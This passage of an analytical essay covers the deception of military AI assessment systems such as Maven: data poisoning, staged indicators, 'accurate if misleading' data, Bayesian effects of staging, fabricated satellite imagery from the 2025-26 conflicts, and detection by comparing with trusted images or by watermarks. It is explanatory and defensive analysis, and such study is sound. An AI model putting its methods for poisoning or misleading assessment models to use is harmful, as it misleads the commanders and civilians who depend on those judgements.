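# Deceiving AI intelligence systems with fabricated images, messages and staged military activity

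## What an AI assessment model does and where its data comes from

Armed forces and intelligence agencies gather far more material about their opponents than their staff can examine, and they now use AI models for much of the first review. An assessment model is an AI system that turns reports and sensor data into a judgement about what an opponent is doing or will do. It is usually a chain of programs in which some find vehicles in pictures or summarise written reports, and others combine the results.

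Military deception means deliberately causing an opponent to believe something false, or to be unable to decide, so that they act to their own disadvantage. Deceiving machines is newer than deceiving people, and it is possible largely because of where the machines get their data: commercial satellite images, news, social media, and the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. An opponent can get false material into most of these sources without breaking into any system.

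### What agencies collect, and what they look for

Intelligence services sort their material by how they obtain it. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the office that heads the American intelligence agencies, lists six "collection disciplines". Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. Imagery intelligence comes from cameras, radar and other sensors that produce pictures. Human intelligence comes from people, and most of its collectors are military attachés and debriefers who work openly rather than spies. Open-source intelligence comes from newspapers, broadcasts, the internet and commercial databases. Measurement and signature intelligence identifies objects by their physical traits, and geospatial intelligence links imagery and other information to places.

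The categories overlap. A picture that an agency buys from a satellite company is both imagery and open-source data, which is information gathered outside classified networks that anyone can see or buy.

Analysts use much of this material to warn of attacks. They seldom find a document that announces one, so they look for indicators, observable signs such as massed vehicles that are more likely if a given event is coming. Grabo, who specialised in warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980, set out the method in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she first wrote as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. She distinguished an indicator, a step that an adversary should or may take before hostilities, from an indication, which is information that the step is under way. Analysts write the expected steps into an indicator list and check incoming reports against it. An indication can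 be a call-up of reservists, a photograph, a diplomatic note or the absence of something normal. Strategic warning can come weeks or months before an attack, while tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving.

Grabo did not think that warning came from counting indicators. A few facts have sometimes been enough, even though long, well-documented lists have at other times failed to convince anyone, and an excess of signs may itself be a reason for suspicion. An older report is often more useful than the newest one, because preparations for war can go back months and an old, doubtful fragment may later fit with newer evidence. AI is attractive for this work because a computer can keep every old fragment and compare it with every new one. But even with a computer, an opponent who can guess the indicator list knows what to hide and what to fake. Grabo listed vulnerability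 to deception among the problems that had outlasted the Cold War.

### From the sensor to the decision

Suppose a commercial satellite photographs a wood near a border, and the picture shows rows of armoured vehicles under netting. Taking the picture is collection. *How the IC Works*, another public guide to the American agencies, calls material at this stage raw intelligence, meaning that nobody has yet thoroughly examined or evaluated it.

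The next step is ingestion. Software takes the file into a common system, records where and when the satellite took the image, and converts it to a format that other programs can use. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI to its forces, recalled in a March 2026 interview that people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. The interview appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven Smart System, which came out of the project and is built by the software company Palantir, puts all the feeds on one map. The installation at the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since.

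The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model (a program trained to recognise objects in pictures) finds the vehicles and labels them. Maven draws a yellow box around each one, and a person can confirm or reject the label. For a written report or a batch of social media posts, a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language) could write a summary instead.

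The system then combines the detection with other evidence. Combining data from different kinds of sensor into one judgement is called sensor fusion. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative case in which software agents combine intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts by nearby civilians about unusual military movement. The agents produce a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and its sources. A system used for warning would instead produce an assessment, for example that a brigade is assembling and will probably attack within a fortnight.

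A person then decides how to act on the assessment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways doubt this is as strong a safeguard as it sounds, because the system shapes the choice before the person sees it, and people under time pressure tend to trust a machine's recommendation and check it less.

Each stage can also discard information. Detection, for example, reduces a picture to a label, a position and perhaps a confidence score. If the vehicles are dummies, the label may still be "tank", and a later program that uses only the label cannot detect the mistake. An analyst can go back to the picture, but only if she has time and a reason to be suspicious.

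### What the model learned and what it reads

Each of these judgements depends on both training data and input data. The model learns from training data, such as labelled pictures of vehicles for a vision model, or web pages, books and code for a language model. Input data is the material it processes when making an assessment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish between attacks on the two. In data poisoning, an opponent corrupts the training data. In the other kind of attack, the opponent feeds the model misleading inputs during operations, such as false sensor signals. Poisoning can leave a lasting fault that is hard to find. A false input to a sound model affects only the judgements that depend on it, although these may include a critical one.

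Models can fail without enemy interference when their inputs stop resembling the training data. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a history of Maven's development with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, recounts how soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because the decline was visible, whereas a competent deceiver tries to produce errors that look like normal results.

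The two bodies of data are also less separate than they seem. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) proposed a family of warning models that staff would correct and retrain overnight, over several cycles. The study was a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. In such a system, a false report that reviewers miss one day could become part of what the model has learned by the next.

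### Why so much of the input is public or bought

The plainest reason is the amount of commercial material. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of the firm's images, and Maxar has launched more satellites since. The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), published by CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, describes the risk of drowning in data and adds that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI systems as they do to older sources.

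Public data is also available sooner than secretly collected data. Anyone can read a social media post as soon as it is published, whereas an agency has to point a secret sensor at the right place and then clear the result for its users. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe platforms that scan social media for outbreaks of violence and alert their users as events unfold. Intelligence agencies and companies already have these platforms.

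The same authors also give a very rough range of $5,000 to $500,000 a year for data licences, far less than the price of a satellite. Classified data stays expensive even after an agency has collected it. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that the department cannot train a model on a classified dataset in commercial data centres and needs its own secure computing.

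News reports and purchased images are also easier to share than secret material. CSIS describes clearing secret material for foreign partners as notoriously slow, so much so that Maven includes a tool to automate part of the process. Maven also limits what each user can see by role and clearance, which Probasco says helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. A news report or purchased image needs far less review and access control. It can go to an ally, or to a contractor whose engineers hold no security clearance, subject mainly to licence terms.

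All of these advantages come from the fact that nobody controls what enters the data. An opponent has to get past a classified network's defences to plant a false document there, but can reach a system that reads social media just by posting something false. An opponent can also put armoured vehicles, or things that look like them, into a commercial satellite picture by parking them where the satellite will pass. Balakrishnan and colleagues list dating-app data among the non-traditional sources that could help to map troop movements, and the news story they cite for it is about fake profiles that Ukraine and Russia used to trick soldiers into revealing intelligence. They also call detecting hidden, poisoned or corrupted data a critical technical challenge for any warning system.

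Secretly collected data can also mislead, since a spy satellite photographs the same field of dummies. But the opponent may not know what secret collection can detect or when, and so has to make more of the deception convincing.

### What is in use in 2026

The American system, Maven, is the best documented. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol's figures. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

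CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Most of the public evidence about Maven concerns targeting, which mainly requires the system to identify and locate objects. Maven has since moved closer to assessment. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, said in an interview for Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. They can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models.

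The figures that officials and researchers give for Maven mostly measure speed and labour. Probasco found that in the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war, and that army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that load equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. These figures don't measure how often the system is right, either in general or when an opponent is feeding it false data.

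Other countries are building comparable systems, including Russia, China and Israel, according to Bresnick and Probasco's *The Data Is the Target* (2026). They also mention reports that even Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. They argue that the spread of such analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, with consequences for civilians who use the same data. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that AI has also played a part in real operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

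### What such systems can predict

Finding vehicles is easier than predicting what their commander will do with them. Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed officials, academics and people from industry in late 2024 and concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints.

The paper cites two systems as clear demonstrations of what AI can offer. Raven Sentry, a US military tool, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and a system from the company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The paper gives no inputs or hit rate for either system and does not discuss whether anyone tried to fool them. Raven Sentry is therefore decent evidence that a military can build a tool to forecast one kind of attack in one country, but hardly any evidence of how well such a tool works against an enemy who knows it exists.

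How far ahead a model can forecast depends on the question. Models that score a country's general risk of instability have the longest claimed range, up to two years for some products, but policymakers often already know the results, for instance that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Forecasts of an expected event with an uncertain outcome, such as an election, work over weeks or perhaps months. Models that predict where something will happen combine imagery with social media and news, usually forecast a week or less ahead, and cover small areas such as the war zone in Ukraine or the Taiwan Strait. These location models are the closest to what a wartime assessment model has to do, and they rely on recent open-source data, the kind an opponent can most easily supply.

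Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the limits to two causes. The first is that wars and coups are rare, and hardly anyone recorded past ones with AI training in mind. Most collections hold dozens or hundreds of samples at best, while the researchers would like tens of thousands. The second is that events depend on individuals, who may be impulsive or opportunistic and who hide their intentions. The researchers add that people who mean to deceive are especially hard to capture in training data.

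One suggested test is whether a model would have foreseen Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the information that analysts had at the time. This seems worth doing, but the Japanese navy was hiding from American officers, not from a model, so a good score would be weak evidence that the model could foresee an attack by an opponent who had studied how it behaves.

AI models have become much more capable since those interviews, as the authors expected. They wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, could change the situation. Stronger reasoning should help a model notice an item that does not fit and weigh rival explanations for it, but it cannot create records of wars that nobody kept or reveal a decision that a leader has not yet made. The authors' more modest proposals have probably aged better. They suggested using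 AI to track indicators more accurately and to work through possible outcomes after a shock, with an analyst treating the output as one more piece of data. The analyst would still have to validate the information and know its provenance, the record of where an item came from and what happened to it on the way.

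## What it means to deceive a model rather than a person

Soldiers noticed that Maven became less accurate when the weather changed, but this was an error rather than a deception, because deception has to be intentional and nobody caused the drop on purpose. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, defined deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". Deception also needs a victim, so a liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone. A deceiver wants the target to form a false belief, act on it, and act in a way that helps the deceiver. People often call a deception successful once the target believes it, although only the last step affects the war.

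Deception usually helps by producing surprise. Posey and Zesinger (2025), in *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, cite the historian Barton Whaley's study of 124 battles between 1914 and 1969. Attackers who achieved neither deception nor surprise inflicted about 1.1 casualties for each one they suffered. The figure was 1.3 with deception alone, 2 with surprise alone and 6.3 with both. Armies that achieved both may have been better in other ways, so deception probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

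Propaganda and hacking overlap with deception but differ from it. Propaganda is meant to persuade an audience, often a whole population, and can be open and truthful. Hacking means getting into a computer system without permission, whereas a deceiver can usually change what the system observes without breaking in. An intruder who plants false records in a training set is hacking in order to deceive, but stealing files alone doesn't mislead anyone about the enemy's plans.

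The definition of deception can leave open whether a model believes anything. If the model assigns a high probability to a false claim, and a person or another program acts on its output, the result is the same as if an analyst had believed the claim.

### Hiding, showing, misleading and confusing

Every deception hides some truth. Daniel and colleagues call this "cover", the military term for secrecy and camouflage. Most deceptions also show the target something false. When Germany prepared to invade the Soviet Union in 1941, it could not hide the build-up along the border, so it made the build-up look like an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain.

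Deceptions also differ in the state of mind they aim to produce. A misleading deception makes the target confident in one wrong answer. Stalin's belief that Germany would send an ultimatum before any attack left him, in Whaley's words, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". The idea seems to have started as an international rumour, and Hitler then encouraged it.

An ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unable to choose between several answers. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, the British threatened several other places around the Mediterranean and twice pretended to postpone the landings. German testimony after the war suggests confusion about both the place and the date. According to a US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the target can be expected to decide late, make no decision at all, or spread its forces across places where they are not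 needed.

Misleading deception gives the deceiver a greater advantage when it works, because the target commits all its forces to the wrong place. It seldom works completely, since careful commanders hold some forces back for other possibilities. Daniel and colleagues therefore treat misleading and ambiguity-increasing deception as ends of a scale, and observe that a deception tends to shift from misleading towards ambiguity when the target resists the false answer.

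### Magruder's principle

Strengthening a belief that the target already holds is easier than changing it. Military writers call this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general of the American Civil War. Heuer (1981) used experimental psychology to explain it in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*. Analysts form an impression early, while the evidence is still unclear. New reports then arrive one at a time, each too small to overturn the impression, so analysts fit each one into it. A secret American review of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war found that analysts had compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never weighed all the reports together.

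The effect can be very strong. British intelligence once tried to discredit a German agent whom it had secretly turned, hoping to make its other double agents look better by comparison. However blatantly the agent misbehaved, the Germans refused to believe he was disloyal. Daniel and colleagues report a survey of ten cases in which secret plans or similar prizes fell into enemy hands. The recipients accepted all five that were planted and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true.

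Changing a belief is possible but harder than reinforcing one. In 1943 the Germans correctly expected the Allies to land in Sicily, so the British floated a corpse ashore with false papers that indicated a landing in Sardinia. Hitler saw the intelligence report on the papers and changed his orders soon afterwards. The evidence was dramatic and came all at once, and experiments suggest that people change their minds in response to evidence of this kind. A feigned invasion of France failed to deceive the Germans that same year because their intelligence correctly judged that Britain did not yet have the forces for a real one.

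Heuer wrote that deceptions which follow the principle seldom fail. The record behind that claim is probably biased because, as he notes in another context, historians write about successful deceptions and people remember them. He also cautions that it is hard to prove a particular mental habit caused a particular misjudgement.

### Operation Fortitude

The standard example is Operation Fortitude, which protected the Normandy landings of June 1944. The Allies could not hide nearly two million troops and several thousand ships in southern England, so they concealed where the troops would land. German planners already favoured the Pas de Calais, the shortest crossing. Fortitude South, the southern part of the plan, supported that view with an army group of real and invented units in south-east England, under General George Patton, whom the Germans respected. According to the false story, Normandy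 would be a diversion and Patton would land at Calais later.

The most dependable channel was a set of double agents. Tavares (2001) recounts in *Operation Fortitude* that by August 1940 British intelligence controlled every German agent in England. The best of them, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, sent reports from 27 fictitious sub-agents. In late April 1944 he told the Germans that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, when one was still in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. A few days later a Polish officer codenamed Brutus reported the same move, and the Germans treated it as confirmed. Klein relates that within three days of the landing, Garbo told Berlin that Normandy was a "red herring" and that Patton's army was still waiting to strike at Calais.

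From 24 April a small team supported the agents by imitating the radio traffic of an army group of more than 150,000 men. Ricklefs's *Fortitude South* describes how the signallers, many of whom had no training in producing convincing military traffic, recorded real exercises on magnetic wire and wrote scripts from them.

Dummy landing craft were placed in the harbours and estuaries of the south-east for German aircraft to see. They were made of scaffolding tube, wood, canvas and empty barrels, according to English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard*. This visual deception mattered less because few German reconnaissance flights got through, and the pilots who did recognised and avoided nearly all the fake airfields.

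The Allies also used real operations and real troops. They bombed the Calais region more heavily than Normandy, but spared key radar stations there so that the Germans could see a fake fleet. On D-Day, aircraft flew in slowly advancing circles over the Channel and dropped radar-reflecting strips to imitate ships approaching Calais at eight knots. The Allies also sent a sick German general home through the real invasion force and told him that he was in Kent.

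The British could also check the results because they were reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, often as quickly as the intended recipients. They could see which parts of the story the Germans accepted and adjust the rest. By May the Germans counted 79 divisions in Britain, but there were only 52. Hitler did not let the German army at Calais send any of its forces to Normandy until 28 July, more than seven weeks after the landing.

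How much Fortitude contributed is still hard to judge, because the Germans expected Calais before it began. Roger Hesketh, who helped to run the operation and wrote its secret history, warned against claiming too much and compared himself to the fly in Aesop that sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust. The northern part of the plan, which threatened Norway, supports his caution. German forces stayed in Norway even though, as Tavares notes, the German units meant to overhear the plan's radio traffic had moved to Finland to listen to the Russians.

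### When the target is a model

Daniel and colleagues describe the target of a deception as a chain of people in which some collect information, others evaluate it or decide what to pass on, and a commander acts on what arrives. An assessment model can now do much of the work of everyone in the chain except the commander.

Deceivers in 1944 studied Hitler's fears and his generals' habits, while someone deceiving a model would want to know which patterns it has learned. Writing in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, in 2020, Jacob Simpson described a warning system that counts things like flights, ship movements and radar signals, learns what normal activity looks like, and flags whatever differs. Nobody has real data from future wars, so the designers must simulate some of it, and the simulation contains their own beliefs about the enemy. An opponent can therefore apply Magruder's principle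 before anyone switches the system on, by strengthening a mistaken belief among the designers, who may then build it into the model.

Simpson also warned that a system that keeps learning could come to treat abnormal activity as normal. People make the same mistake. In February 1942 two German warships escaped through the English Channel after the Germans increased their radar jamming so gradually that British operators got used to it.

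Some human weaknesses are easier to fix in a model. Heuer suggested that analysts should sometimes rethink a problem from scratch, though he knew of no evidence that people can do it. A computer can run the whole assessment again without the previous conclusion. It can also leave out a source that turns out to be false, whereas people in experiments Heuer cites kept an impression even after learning that its basis was invented. Removing the source only works if the false information is not already in summaries or training data that the system still uses. Simpson assumed that AI would not understand the context of what it observed. That assumption is much weaker in 2026, because current models can propose several explanations for the same troop movement, including that it was staged.

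One mistake can also repeat wherever the same model is in use. Two analysts have different training and memories, so one may doubt what the other accepts. Two headquarters that run the same model on the same false picture will often get the same wrong answer, and their agreement may look like confirmation. Differences in their other data and instructions can prevent this, and I know of no published measurement of how often it would happen in a military system. An opponent who had a copy of the model, or a close imitation, could also test a deception beforehand, whereas the British had to wait for decoded messages to learn whether theirs was working. Sharing a model also helps the defender, because a developer who finds the fault can correct it for every user.

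In most cases a person remains the final target. Simpson mainly wanted to make commanders distrust their own system, and he thought a single successful deception might do permanent damage. That is a guess, but the logic is sound, because an opponent gains both when a commander trusts a wrong assessment and when the commander ignores a right one. If a system acts without waiting for a person, its owners still suffer the consequences.

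### True data that misleads

The definition of deception does not require any item to be false. Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommend feeding opponents and their AI systems "accurate if misleading data". Their example is the battle of Cannae in 216 BCE. Hannibal put his weaker troops in the centre, where the Romans could see them. The Romans attacked there, and his stronger troops closed in from both sides and destroyed nearly the whole Roman army.

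Hannibal's centre at Cannae really was weak, so a Roman scout who reported this would have been right. But Hannibal intended the Romans to conclude that attacking the centre would win the battle. That conclusion was false, and the Roman army was destroyed acting on it. This counts as deception even though every soldier on the field was real. Displaying real forces is not deceptive in itself. If a state parades real tanks to discourage an attack, and its neighbour correctly concludes that it is well armed, the state has not misled anyone.

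The Soviet exercises near Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 are harder to classify. Daniel and colleagues say that Moscow kept troops exercising there before it had decided whether to invade. The exercises were real, and until Moscow decided, it had no fixed plan to conceal. The exercises were deceptive to the extent that Moscow wanted the Czechs to think it was not considering an invasion, but we cannot tell from the troop movements alone whether it wanted that.

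Cases like these limit what authentication can do. A model could confirm that a picture is genuine, recent and from the right place, and still reach the conclusion the opponent wanted. Fortitude mixed a great deal of truth with its inventions, and one deception expert put the ideal share of truth at 80 to 90 per cent. The model also has to estimate how likely the same evidence would be if the opponent had staged it.

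### How much a staged sign is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate this. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that vehicles mass near the border 80 per cent of the time when an attack is coming and 4 per cent of the time when none is. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. Seeing the vehicles therefore raises the odds to 20 to 19, a chance of about 51 per cent.

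Suppose an opponent who plans no attack stages the same sign 30 per cent of the time. In the other 70 per cent of cases, the sign still appears by chance at the old rate of 4 per cent, which adds 2.8 points. It therefore appears in 32.8 per cent of cases without an attack. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.4, and seeing the sign raises the chance of an attack to only about 11 per cent.

If a model does not account for staging, it will still put the chance of an attack at 51 per cent, and its owners may send troops to meet an attack that is not coming. Accounting for staging lowers the estimate to 11 per cent, even when the attack is real, so the opponent can gain either way. This also helps explain why misleading deceptions shift towards creating ambiguity, since once the target suspects staging, the sign is no longer good evidence of whether an attack is coming.

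Hiding vehicles makes their apparent absence weaker evidence against an attack. If the opponent hides nothing, seeing no vehicles lowers the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If an opponent planning an attack can hide half of the build-ups that would otherwise be visible, seeing no vehicles lowers it only to about 3 per cent.

Part of Magruder's principle also follows from the arithmetic of probability, even for a reasoner with no human biases. Raising a model's confidence in a false answer to 90 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 if the model starts at 70 per cent, and 81 if it starts at 10 per cent.

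The 30 per cent is the weak point of the calculation, because the answer depends heavily on it and nobody has a reliable count of how often a given opponent stages a given sign. With a figure of 10 per cent, the sighting would raise the chance of an attack to about 24 per cent. Guessing too high is also dangerous, because at 90 per cent the sight of massed vehicles would make an attack seem slightly less likely than before. Heuer saw a similar danger in human analysts, who can explain almost any evidence as part of a deception once they have assumed there is one. He thought this had troubled the CIA's long effort to decide whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine.

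## Fabricated imagery, and how it can be detected or ruled out

Suppose an assessment model receives a satellite picture of a bomb crater on an enemy runway. A program may have generated the whole picture, or someone may have added the crater to a real photograph or passed off an old photograph of a crater as new. Checking the file, its origin or the place itself can often expose these deceptions. The enemy may also have painted a crater on an undamaged runway to discourage a second attack. Examining the file can't reveal that trick, because the photograph is authentic and accurately shows the painted runway.

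### How image generators produce overhead views

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a study for the Swiss defence procurement office armasuisse, describes how they work. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures step by step, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description. An older type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains two networks against each other, one that makes pictures and one that tries to tell them from real ones.

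To generate overhead views, developers usually train a general model further on satellite pictures. They can also guide it with map data. Meier cites researchers who generated satellite images of Scotland from OpenStreetMap, a public map.

A generator can also repaint only one part of a real photograph, a technique known as inpainting. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, used inpainting for 10 of the 30 altered satellite images they made at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They chose a sensible place for each object by hand and matched its size in metres to the original, since an aircraft of the wrong length would look false. Earlier collections of fakes had blurred areas, warped shapes and web logos.

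Fake overhead images are hard to spot by eye because they lack the usual clues, such as malformed hands or faces, and few people know what a refinery fire looks like from orbit. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW's *Fact check* (2026) that most likely nobody would notice a small change to a satellite image. According to *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025), errors in generated landscapes, such as repeating terrain or mismatched shadows, tend to be subtle and spread over a large area.

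People are bad at telling real images from fabricated ones, even when the subject is familiar. Meier cites one experiment in which participants misjudged 38.7 per cent of photographs, and another in which 1,276 people were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. Professional imagery analysts would presumably do better than the public on overhead views, but generators have improved since those experiments.

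### Fakes from the conflicts of 2025 and 2026

Most exposed fakes began as real photographs. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and the day after the ceasefire a pro-Pakistan account posted a picture of six craters at India's Jammu airbase. Pham (2025), reporting for France 24, describes how the open-source analyst Aurora Intel showed that someone had edited the damage in. An image from the European satellite Sentinel-2 on 11 May showed no craters. Another analyst, Damien Symon, exposed a picture of two craters at Adampur airbase that users had shared as proof of a destroyed Indian missile battery. Sentinel-2 again showed no craters there.

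An Indian account posted a very sharp picture of a bombed hangar at Bholari in Pakistan. France 24 traced it to a Reddit user who said it was a real satellite image enhanced with AI. France 24 then compared it with an image from the satellite company Maxar. The Maxar image showed damage to the roof, but the AI had removed a low wall and changed the roof's pattern. A model that relied on the enhanced picture would be right that the strike had hit the hangar, but could be badly wrong about the extent of the damage.

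Symon also found real photographs with false captions. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster whose account is openly partisan, lists several of these findings. One picture was said to show a fighter that Pakistan had hit at Adampur. It dated from March 2025, before the fighting, and showed a different type of aircraft near soot from routine engine tests. Software that looks for AI-generated images would not flag a picture like this, because the photograph itself is real.

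The 2026 war with Iran produced many more fakes. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar that it said Iran had destroyed in Qatar. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, researchers noticed a row of cars parked in identical positions in both. The "before" picture was a Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain, taken more than a year earlier. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* points out that the "after" picture contained buildings missing from the "before" picture. Google's detection tool also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to images they make.

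Genuine satellite images showed that Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, including a white dome visible in the fake. Anyone who rejected the claim of damage along with the fake image would have been wrong. Exposing a fake removes one piece of evidence for an event, but it doesn't show that the event didn't happen.

Investigators exposed other fakes from the war in different ways:

- An account on X posed as MizarVision, a real Shanghai satellite-intelligence company, and posted a picture of smoke over a Qatari refinery. DW noticed that all the explosions were at nearly the same stage, and the company had already said that such accounts were impostors.
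- Pictures appeared to show that Iran had painted aircraft on the ground as decoys. The analyst Tal Hagin flagged one with gibberish coordinates, and the news agency AFP found SynthID in it. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* traces how the story spread. In this case somebody had faked the evidence of a deception.
- Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* compared the buildings in a viral picture with satellite views of several bases, found no match, and then found SynthID.

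In May 2026 Russian channels shared a picture of craters at Ukraine's Bila Tserkva airfield as proof that an Oreshnik ballistic missile had hit the airfield. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, found no such craters in Sentinel-2 images from 24 and 26 May. It also traced the picture to a Telegram user who had written that he made it in one minute to mock people demanding proof, so he apparently had not meant to deceive anyone.

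Comparison with a trusted image is the most convincing of these methods, but a suitable image isn't always available. Sentinel-2 images are free, but each pixel covers about 10 metres at best, which is enough to check for large craters but far too coarse to check for a missile launcher. Sharper commercial images may be unavailable when people most need them. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing The Economist, reports that the satellite company Planet Labs held back high-resolution images of the Middle East for two weeks during the war. DW says operators imposed such limits to stop anyone using the images for targeting. This also left outside investigators with less to check a fake against, although a government with its own satellites would have been less affected.

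The known cases probably make fakes look easier to catch than they are, because undetected fakes are not counted. Many of the known fakes were also crude, and their makers seem to have aimed at the public rather than at analysts or models.

### Google's image tool of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth. A user could zoom in on a place and type a description, and Google's Nano Banana 2 model would make a picture based on Google Earth's images of that place. Google suggested using it for property plans or for pictures of Pompeii before the eruption.

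Analysts objected at once. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that NPR staff easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. In tests, AFP used the tool to make images of a nuclear site in Iran and a bomb crater in Russia, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher who was among the first to warn about the tool, said it had refused none of his requests.

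Van Ess mainly objected that investigators use Google Earth to check whether other pictures are real, and fakes would now come from Google Earth itself. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public images, expected fakes to spread faster because making them took a single click. He also expected governments to dismiss more genuine images as fake.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda used Google's tool to put a false Russian missile silo beside a real one. Google had told critics that every picture carried its SynthID watermark, so anyone in doubt could check it with Google's tools. Korda wrote that researchers had quickly disproved this, and that a casual viewer wouldn't bother to check anyway. The effort of checking matters less for an intelligence agency, which could have software check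 every incoming picture. But a watermark only identifies pictures from generators that add one, and an opponent can use a generator that doesn't.

Korda worried that such pictures could cause panic, sudden swings in public opinion and damage to the reputation of satellite analysis. He did not think they were likely to start wars or influence targeting on their own. This seems right for a picture that reaches a government through social media, since the government can usually check it before acting.

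Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, a day after launching it, and said that users had shared pictures that appeared to break its rules. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* that the company plans to bring it back with stricter safeguards. The withdrawal made faking a little less convenient, but people had made the earlier fakes without this feature.

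### Could fakes enter military collection?

Meier describes how an opponent could use generated images to flood the open sources that an army's intelligence staff read. The fakes could use up the staff's time or hide a genuine picture, such as a leaked photograph that reveals where an air-defence battery stands. This is mainly an ambiguity-increasing deception, as defined earlier, and it can work even if the target believes none of the fakes.

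The argument depends on software being able to judge whether each generated picture is realistic and suits its purpose. In March 2025 Meier wrote that a person still had to do this and called automating it an open research problem. AI models have become much better at examining pictures since then, so the assumption is more plausible now. But the defender can also use these better models to sort the flood of pictures, and it isn't obvious who gains more.

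The closest precedent Meier gives is from 2014, when the Islamic State group spread pictures of its convoys under a single hashtag as it advanced on the Iraqi city of Mosul. Meier thinks the mass of images made the force look larger and probably helped to paralyse the Iraqi army's decision-making. But the pictures were not AI-generated, and nobody has measured how much they contributed.

Fabricated images can also enter through the supply of commercial satellite images. In a scenario that Meier calls hypothetical, an intruder breaks into the supply chain and secretly adds generated images. The buyer then underestimates the enemy's forces in some area and suffers heavy losses there. This is much harder than posting a picture on X, because the intruder has to stay unnoticed, the fakes have to fit the real images around them, and the buyer has to be badly prepared to check them.

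The fakes from India, Pakistan, Iran and Ukraine all reached the public through social media or news outlets. They are good evidence that such pictures are cheap to make and can spread to millions of people within days, but not that a generated image has entered an intelligence agency's purchased imagery or changed a military decision. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that this has never happened, because an agency that had been fooled would probably keep it secret.

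### How well forensic detectors work

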